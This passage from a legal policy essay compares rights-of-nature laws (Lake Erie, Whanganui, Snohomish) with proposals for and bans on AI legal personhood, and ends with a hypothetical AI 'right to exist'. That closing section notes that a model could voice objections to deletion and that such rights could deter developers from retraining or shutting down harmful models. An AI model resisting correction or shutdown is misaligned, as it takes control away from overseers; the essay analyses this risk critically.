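The Act settled a very old dispute, gave the river permanent representation and gave Māori values a role in public decisions, but it did not give the river a veto over its use. It left existing private property rights in place and did not change rights to the water itself, so a hydroelectric scheme could go on diverting water from the headwaters. It also sets no limit on sediment or farm runoff, so the river's water quality still depends on ordinary regulation and on how farmers and other landowners behave.

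The Whanganui Act therefore shows that legal personhood for a river can work, which counts against the view that the idea is incoherent. It is weaker evidence that personhood makes water cleaner. The Act would also be hard to copy on Lake Erie, where a comparable settlement would have to include four states, Ontario, two national governments, Indigenous nations and thousands of farms.

### Whether rights add anything to regulation

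The main obstacle in Toledo was probably that the law allowed most of the runoff, rather than a lack of standing. After the 2014 water crisis, a plaintiff with a personal injury would not have been hard to find. An ordinary statute could have restricted the runoff without giving the lake any rights. Kilbert suggests requiring farms to follow specific practices that reduce runoff and applying the state's stricter rules for large livestock operations to smaller ones.

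Some places already have strong protection without rights of their own. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds navigable waters in trust for its people and has a duty to protect them. In 1983, California's Supreme Court used the doctrine to require the state to consider how Los Angeles harmed Mono Lake by using water that fed it. Ohio also holds Lake Erie in trust, as the state acknowledged in the LEBOR case. But the doctrine varies greatly between states, and Colorado's courts have given it almost no effect.

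Rights could add more where an injury to nature harms no particular person. Gallentine borrows an example from Erin Ryan and colleagues, in which the public trust doctrine protects enough water in a river for kayakers and anglers but not enough for endangered mussels. A guardian could sue for the water the mussels need. A guardian could also monitor the river between lawsuits and make sure that damages were spent on repairing it. These measures would add to most regulation, though they come more from the guardian's powers and the trust fund than from a general right to flourish.

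CELDF's supporters could answer that they wanted a right that would work without the legislature's help. But that right left judges to decide how much fertilizer is too much, which brings back the problem of vagueness.

### The comparison with Happy the elephant

Liddell thinks advocates would do better to start with individual animals, and compares LEBOR with the case of Happy, an Asian elephant born in 1971. She came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977 and had lived without an elephant companion since 2006. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked a New York court to move her to a sanctuary. It sought a writ of habeas corpus, which people use to challenge unlawful imprisonment.

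Liddell argues that everyone knows where an elephant begins and ends, whereas a watershed is huge and constantly changing. It is also much easier to tell when an elephant has ceased to exist. Laws that protect individual humans could therefore extend to an elephant with fewer changes than to a watershed. Nobody in the case of Happy the elephant had trouble understanding what she was or what moving her would involve.

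She lost anyway. In 2022 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled five to two that habeas corpus protects only human beings. The majority reasoned that rights come with legal duties, which animals cannot bear. It also feared that a ruling for Happy would lead to claims for pigs, cows and chickens and would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership. It concluded that such a large change was a matter for the legislature.

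Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson stressed that the case concerned one elephant's right to a hearing, and that New York judges had long developed the common law without waiting for legislators. Rivera argued that Happy had a right to liberty and had committed no crime.

The result weakens Liddell's recommendation, because Happy's case had the definite right-holder and specific remedy that LEBOR lacked, and the majority still saw no way to limit what would follow. Liddell also overstates the importance of the lake's uncertain boundaries. Zouhary's questions were mostly about which human activities would violate the lake's rights, and a precise map of the watershed would not have answered them.

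The more important difference is whether judges or voters were asked to grant the right. Happy's lawyers asked judges to extend an existing right to an elephant, and the judges said that decision belonged to the legislature. Toledo's voters had passed a law, but the city lacked the authority to legislate for the whole lake. Neither court ruled out a legislature with the necessary authority giving rights to an animal or a lake.

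### American attempts since Toledo

Local laws have continued to fail in court. Law firm Beveridge & Diamond's commentary *City in Washington Votes to Grant Local River Legally Enforceable Right* reports that a Florida court struck down a county's law because the state had prohibited local governments from giving rights to nature.

Voters in Everett, Washington, approved a narrower version in November 2024. Initiative 24-03 gave rights to the Snohomish River watershed but covered only activities within the city limits. According to the Snohomish County Auditor's *Local Voters' Pamphlet* (2024), someone who sued would not have to prove the cause of the damage "to a scientific certainty", and the city would have to spend any damages on restoring the watershed. The measure received 56.7 percent of the vote, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish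 River Didn't Hold Up* (2025). Local developers and a builders' association challenged it in January 2025.

Judge Jennifer Langbehn of the county's Superior Court invalidated the initiative that November. The Herald's *Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters* (2025) gives her reasons as the limits on local initiatives and a conflict with state and federal rules. Standing for Nature, the group behind the measure, said it would appeal, according to KUOW's *Can a watershed have legal rights?*

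Everett's law avoided LEBOR's most obvious excess, its reach far beyond the city, but still failed on the question of local power. This supports Gallentine's view that cities are the wrong place to start. CELDF can point out that an industry group again defeated a voter-approved law.

CELDF now also works at the state level, backing the Great Lakes and States Water Bill of Rights, which was before the New York State Assembly in 2026. Its allies hope for similar laws in the other seven Great Lakes states. A state law would not face the limits on city power that defeated LEBOR, but federal law could still override it, or a court could find it too vague.

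Advocates for the Detroit River have gone less far. Fornes (2026), in *Is the Detroit River alive?*, reports that some are exploring whether legal personhood would help protect it, but describes no bill or ballot measure. These groups mainly want people to treat the river with more respect, and legal standing may not be an immediate goal. O'Dell told Planet Detroit, which published the article, that LEBOR's defeat could still show people how strongly corporations will resist.

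Tribal governments have had more success in adopting such laws. Their authority does not come from a state, so they do not face the same limits as a city, although they have restricted power over people and land outside their reservations. At least eight federally recognized tribes have recognized rights of rivers or other parts of nature, according to Native News Online. In 2019, the year of Toledo's vote, the Yurok Tribe recognized the Klamath River's right to exist, flourish and naturally evolve, the same rights LEBOR gave Lake Erie. The Colorado River Tribes recognized rights of the Colorado River in November 2025.

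## How the case bears on legal rights for AI

Writers on AI and the law seldom mention the Lake Erie case, though the technology journalist Wendy Grossman (2020) based a column, *The rights stuff*, on it. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, studied laws that deny personhood to both nature and AI, but cited the Toledo ruling only in a footnote.

Others argue from rights of nature in general, or from the legal status of rivers abroad. In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) relies on Ecuador's constitution and on rivers in New Zealand, India and Colombia. The book's index lists CELDF and the Tamaqua ordinance, but not Lake Erie, Toledo or Drewes Farms. Gellers also draws on the philosopher David Gunkel, whose *Robot Rights* came out in 2018, before Toledo voted. These arguments never depended on LEBOR, so its defeat does not directly undermine them.

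### Grossman's argument from the lake

Grossman's column began with a news story that AI policy expert Joanna Bryson had shared on Twitter. Grossman thought the lake showed the "fatuousness" of giving robots legal personality, because the reasons for protecting a lake do not apply to a machine.

Toledo's residents wanted to force action on pollution that was harming both them and the lake. In Grossman's view, the lake's rights gave power to the people who depended on it, whether or not the lake was conscious. Hindu idols hold rights in India for a similar reason. People make idols, as they make robots, but an idol's rights let someone act for the community that values it. Grossman saw no such community behind robot rights. Proposals for robot rights generally assume that a robot must first become intelligent and conscious, and they are not meant to help injured people obtain redress.

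Nicholas Bohm, who replied to Bryson, separated standing from legal personality. Personality depends on what something is, while standing depends on "what it's your business to mind". If a brick falls from a building onto a stranger's head, an outraged passer-by has no standing to sue the owner. A brick with legal personality could sue for its own damage. The law can widen standing without creating new legal persons. The European Union's data protection law, for example, lets civil society groups seek redress for individuals. Ohio could likewise have let Toledo's residents sue over farm runoff without giving the lake any rights.

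Bryson argued that a lake is unique and people can damage it beyond repair, whereas digital technology is usually "fungible and upgradeable", so one copy can replace another. Grossman uses an example from the television series *Humans*, in which a man with Alzheimer's disease loses an old care robot that holds his memories. The robot does not need a right to sue on his behalf, because his family or health workers could act for him and someone could move the memories to a new machine.

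In the column, Grossman incorrectly wrote that Ohio appeals judges had found the federal judge mistaken and that the lake still had its rights. *Ferner v. State* only revived a separate state lawsuit. The error barely affects the column's argument, which depends on why residents wanted the law, not on whether it survived.

A more serious difficulty is that some people now depend on particular AI systems. Fox News cites a survey by the marketing firm Fractl in which 22 percent of users reported an emotional connection with a chatbot. If a company withdraws the chatbot, those users lose something, much as people around a polluted lake do. Bohm's distinction still addresses this difficulty, because a legislature could protect the users directly without giving the chatbot rights.

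Grossman's case is weaker against rights meant to protect an AI system for its own sake. There, the column relies on Bryson's argument that designers who can install suffering can also remove it, which assumes they would know whether they had installed it. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

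### Protection without proof of consciousness

The lake example can also support legal protection for AI. If a lake can hold rights without being conscious, uncertainty about whether an AI system is conscious does not prevent the law from protecting it.

Gellers asks under what conditions some robots might be eligible for rights, and applies the answer to animal-like companion robots and humanoid sex robots. He argues, in part, that climate change and humanlike machines have both blurred the boundary between people and everything else. Gunkel's approach doesn't require proof of consciousness, because it starts from the relationships people form with a thing rather than the thing's inner properties.

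This shows that a legislature could give AI rights, but not that it should. Chesterman (2026) makes the same distinction in *From Slaves to Synths*. He thinks most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but none has to and all should refrain for now. A state may create a legal person because doing so is useful (an instrumental reason) or because the entity deserves it (an inherent reason).

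The main instrumental reason for making AI a legal person is liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that if a driverless car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. LEBOR is not a precedent for making AI liable, because it gave Lake Erie rights but no duties.

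The lake example also does little to support the inherent reason for giving AI legal rights. Liebman explains that supporters of rights for nature believe ecosystems have value in themselves, whether or not they feel anything, but the ethical case for AI rests on capacities such as consciousness and the ability to suffer. Anyone who uses the lake to set aside the question of consciousness also sets aside the main ethical reason for protecting an AI system, and needs to offer another.

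### Whether a river with rights is still an object

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, think river cases are a poor model for AI because they involve the wrong kind of personhood. A corporation is a "fictional" legal person, which the law creates, gives rights and can dissolve. A human being exists independently of the law, which recognizes that person by granting what the paper calls legal identity. This brings rights that a state cannot simply withdraw, such as freedom from slavery.

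On this account, a river remains an object even after a legislature gives it personhood. The legal person is an organization of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. Alexander and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grandfather and his art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. If a legislature created a fictional person for an AI model, it would likewise create something like a company alongside the model. The model itself would still have no rights, and no legal control over the company.

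That arrangement suits a river because people do not want to marry it or free it from bondage, and a river cannot ask for either. People may want to do both with humanlike robots. The long relationship between Māori and the Whanganui River also guided the choice of custodians and their duties, but AI is too new to have traditional custodians.

The claim that the river stays an object is a debatable interpretation, since New Zealand's Act gives personhood to the river itself. The point about custodians is stronger. It also applies to Toledo, because LEBOR did not build on any established guardianship of the lake, which makes Lake Erie closer to AI in this respect than the Whanganui is.

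Alexander and colleagues conclude that the law should keep treating current AI systems as objects, but that legal identity may eventually suit a small class of very humanlike systems. Their reason is legal consistency, and they do not assume that such systems would be conscious. They also deny that fictional personhood is a first step toward legal identity, because a corporation cannot turn into a human being. If they are right, AI would have been no closer to rights of its own even if the Lake Erie law had succeeded.

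### Laws that exclude nature and AI together

State legislators have linked nature and AI more directly than most scholars have. Under a 2022 Idaho law, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ..." (Idaho Legislature, *Personhood Status*, 2023). Liebman reports that the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue. Nichols knew of no campaign for such rights in Idaho and called the bill "proactive". For AI, she cited a planned robot brothel in Texas that she said had been about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers this and her other examples misleading.

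Nichols's first draft barred personhood for "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception. She had to correct it because humans are animals and corporations are arguably inanimate. The final version covers only nonhuman animals and preserves the status of existing kinds of corporations and other legal entities.

Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024). Under this law, public bodies, including courts and the legislature itself, may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories of things, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants and weather. Liebman notes that the law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person. The law therefore rules out both a corporate form of personhood for AI and the legal identity that Alexander and colleagues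 have in mind.

Residents who wanted rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake testified against the Utah bill. Debele observes in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence* that the bill's ban on rights for nature responded to an existing movement, while its ban on AI personhood was "purely speculative".

In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which had represented Happy the elephant, challenged the Utah law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face", so the objection raised against LEBOR has now been raised against a law that opposes nonhuman rights. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was valid, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described it as still pending in June 2026.

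The clearest link between a river and AI comes from Washington State. Three months after Everett's voters gave rights to the Snohomish River watershed, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill that used Utah's list and so also covered AI. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states that have considered or passed laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. It objects that none of these laws expires or requires lawmakers to review the science, and suggests a ten-year limit. Its count includes North Dakota, but Liebman reports that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

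Ohio's proposal covers only AI. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced *H. B. No. 469* in the Ohio General Assembly on September 23, 2025. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and deny them "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". AI systems could not marry, own property or run a company. Owners and users would be responsible for harm an AI system caused, and developers could be liable for defects.

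Claggett wants to stop people from blaming a machine for their own conduct. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports that Claggett also believes humans differ fundamentally from AI because God made them in his image. In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), Alexander and Simon agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots, but object to a legislature deciding whether AI can have feelings. They point out that the law does not treat animals as persons and has never needed to declare that animals feel nothing.

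Ohio's 2019 bar on suits by nature does not mention AI, so it would not stop someone from suing in an AI system's name. House Bill 469 would fill that gap, but it has made little progress. *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, and the bill was still pending in June 2026. It will lapse when the legislative session ends on December 31, 2026, unless both chambers pass it first.

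### Testing an AI "right to exist"

No American law gives an AI system a right to exist, but a hypothetical one can show how far Judge Zouhary's reasoning extends. Suppose a state borrowed LEBOR's wording to give every AI model the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and kept LEBOR's daily fines, strict liability and lawsuits by any resident.

Deleting a model would be the easiest case. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Erasing every copy of the weights would presumably violate the right, though erasing one copy of fifty probably would not. This law would therefore have one clear prohibition, whereas Zouhary found none in LEBOR.

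Pausing a model is harder to judge. If a company stops running a model but keeps its weights, the model still exists as a file. But if existing means running, the company might break the law whenever it shuts down a server. The answer depends on whether the right belongs to the weights, to each running copy or to the product that customers know by name, which the invented law does not specify.

Retraining changes the weights, and Alexander and colleagues note that it is unclear whether an update resembles a person learning something or one individual replacing another. If any change infringes the right, every update is illegal. If only a large change does, a developer needs to know how large, and whether a court would judge each small update separately or a year of updates together. Farmers had the same problem under LEBOR, because they could not tell how much fertilizer would violate the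 lake's rights. The right to "naturally evolve" is even harder to apply to a model, which changes only when someone changes it, so a company might violate that right by leaving the model alone.

Zouhary's vagueness ruling would therefore apply almost unchanged to a law with these penalties. The uncertainty could also be dangerous, because developers may need to retrain or shut down a model that behaves harmfully, and the threat of daily fines could make them hesitate.

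A legislature could avoid the problem with a narrower rule, such as requiring companies to keep a copy of every released model's weights for ten years. A company could easily tell whether it had complied. But the rule would work just as well without giving the model any rights. Kilbert's proposal for farm plans had the same difficulty.

Bryson's comparison between lakes and software is most useful when considering remedies. LEBOR required polluters to pay for restoring the lake, which could take years and might never fully succeed. A company could restore a deleted AI model exactly, perhaps within hours, if it had kept a copy of the model's weights, but no payment could restore the model if no copy survived.

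An AI rights law that, like LEBOR, appointed no guardian would cause trouble too. One resident might sue to stop a company from retiring a model, while another claimed that the model was suffering and should be turned off. The developer would know the model best, but would usually be the defendant. A court could appoint an independent guardian, as Stone proposed for natural objects, but the guardian would still have to decide what was good for the model.

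Unlike a lake, a chatbot can answer when someone asks what it wants. A guardian could consider its answers, but they would be limited evidence because the developer's training shapes them. A company could train a model to say that it welcomes deletion or that it objects. A court would need a way to tell whether the answers reflected any interests of the model's own, and no such test is available.

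Zouhary's other ground, that Toledo had exceeded its power, mostly does not apply to AI. It depended on Lake Erie extending far beyond the city. An AI model is not a shared natural resource, and a state legislature does not need home rule powers to pass a law about AI. A city would still be a poor place to start, because a model may run on servers in several states at once. If Ohio passed House Bill 469, a Toledo ordinance giving rights to AI would also conflict with state law, as LEBOR did.
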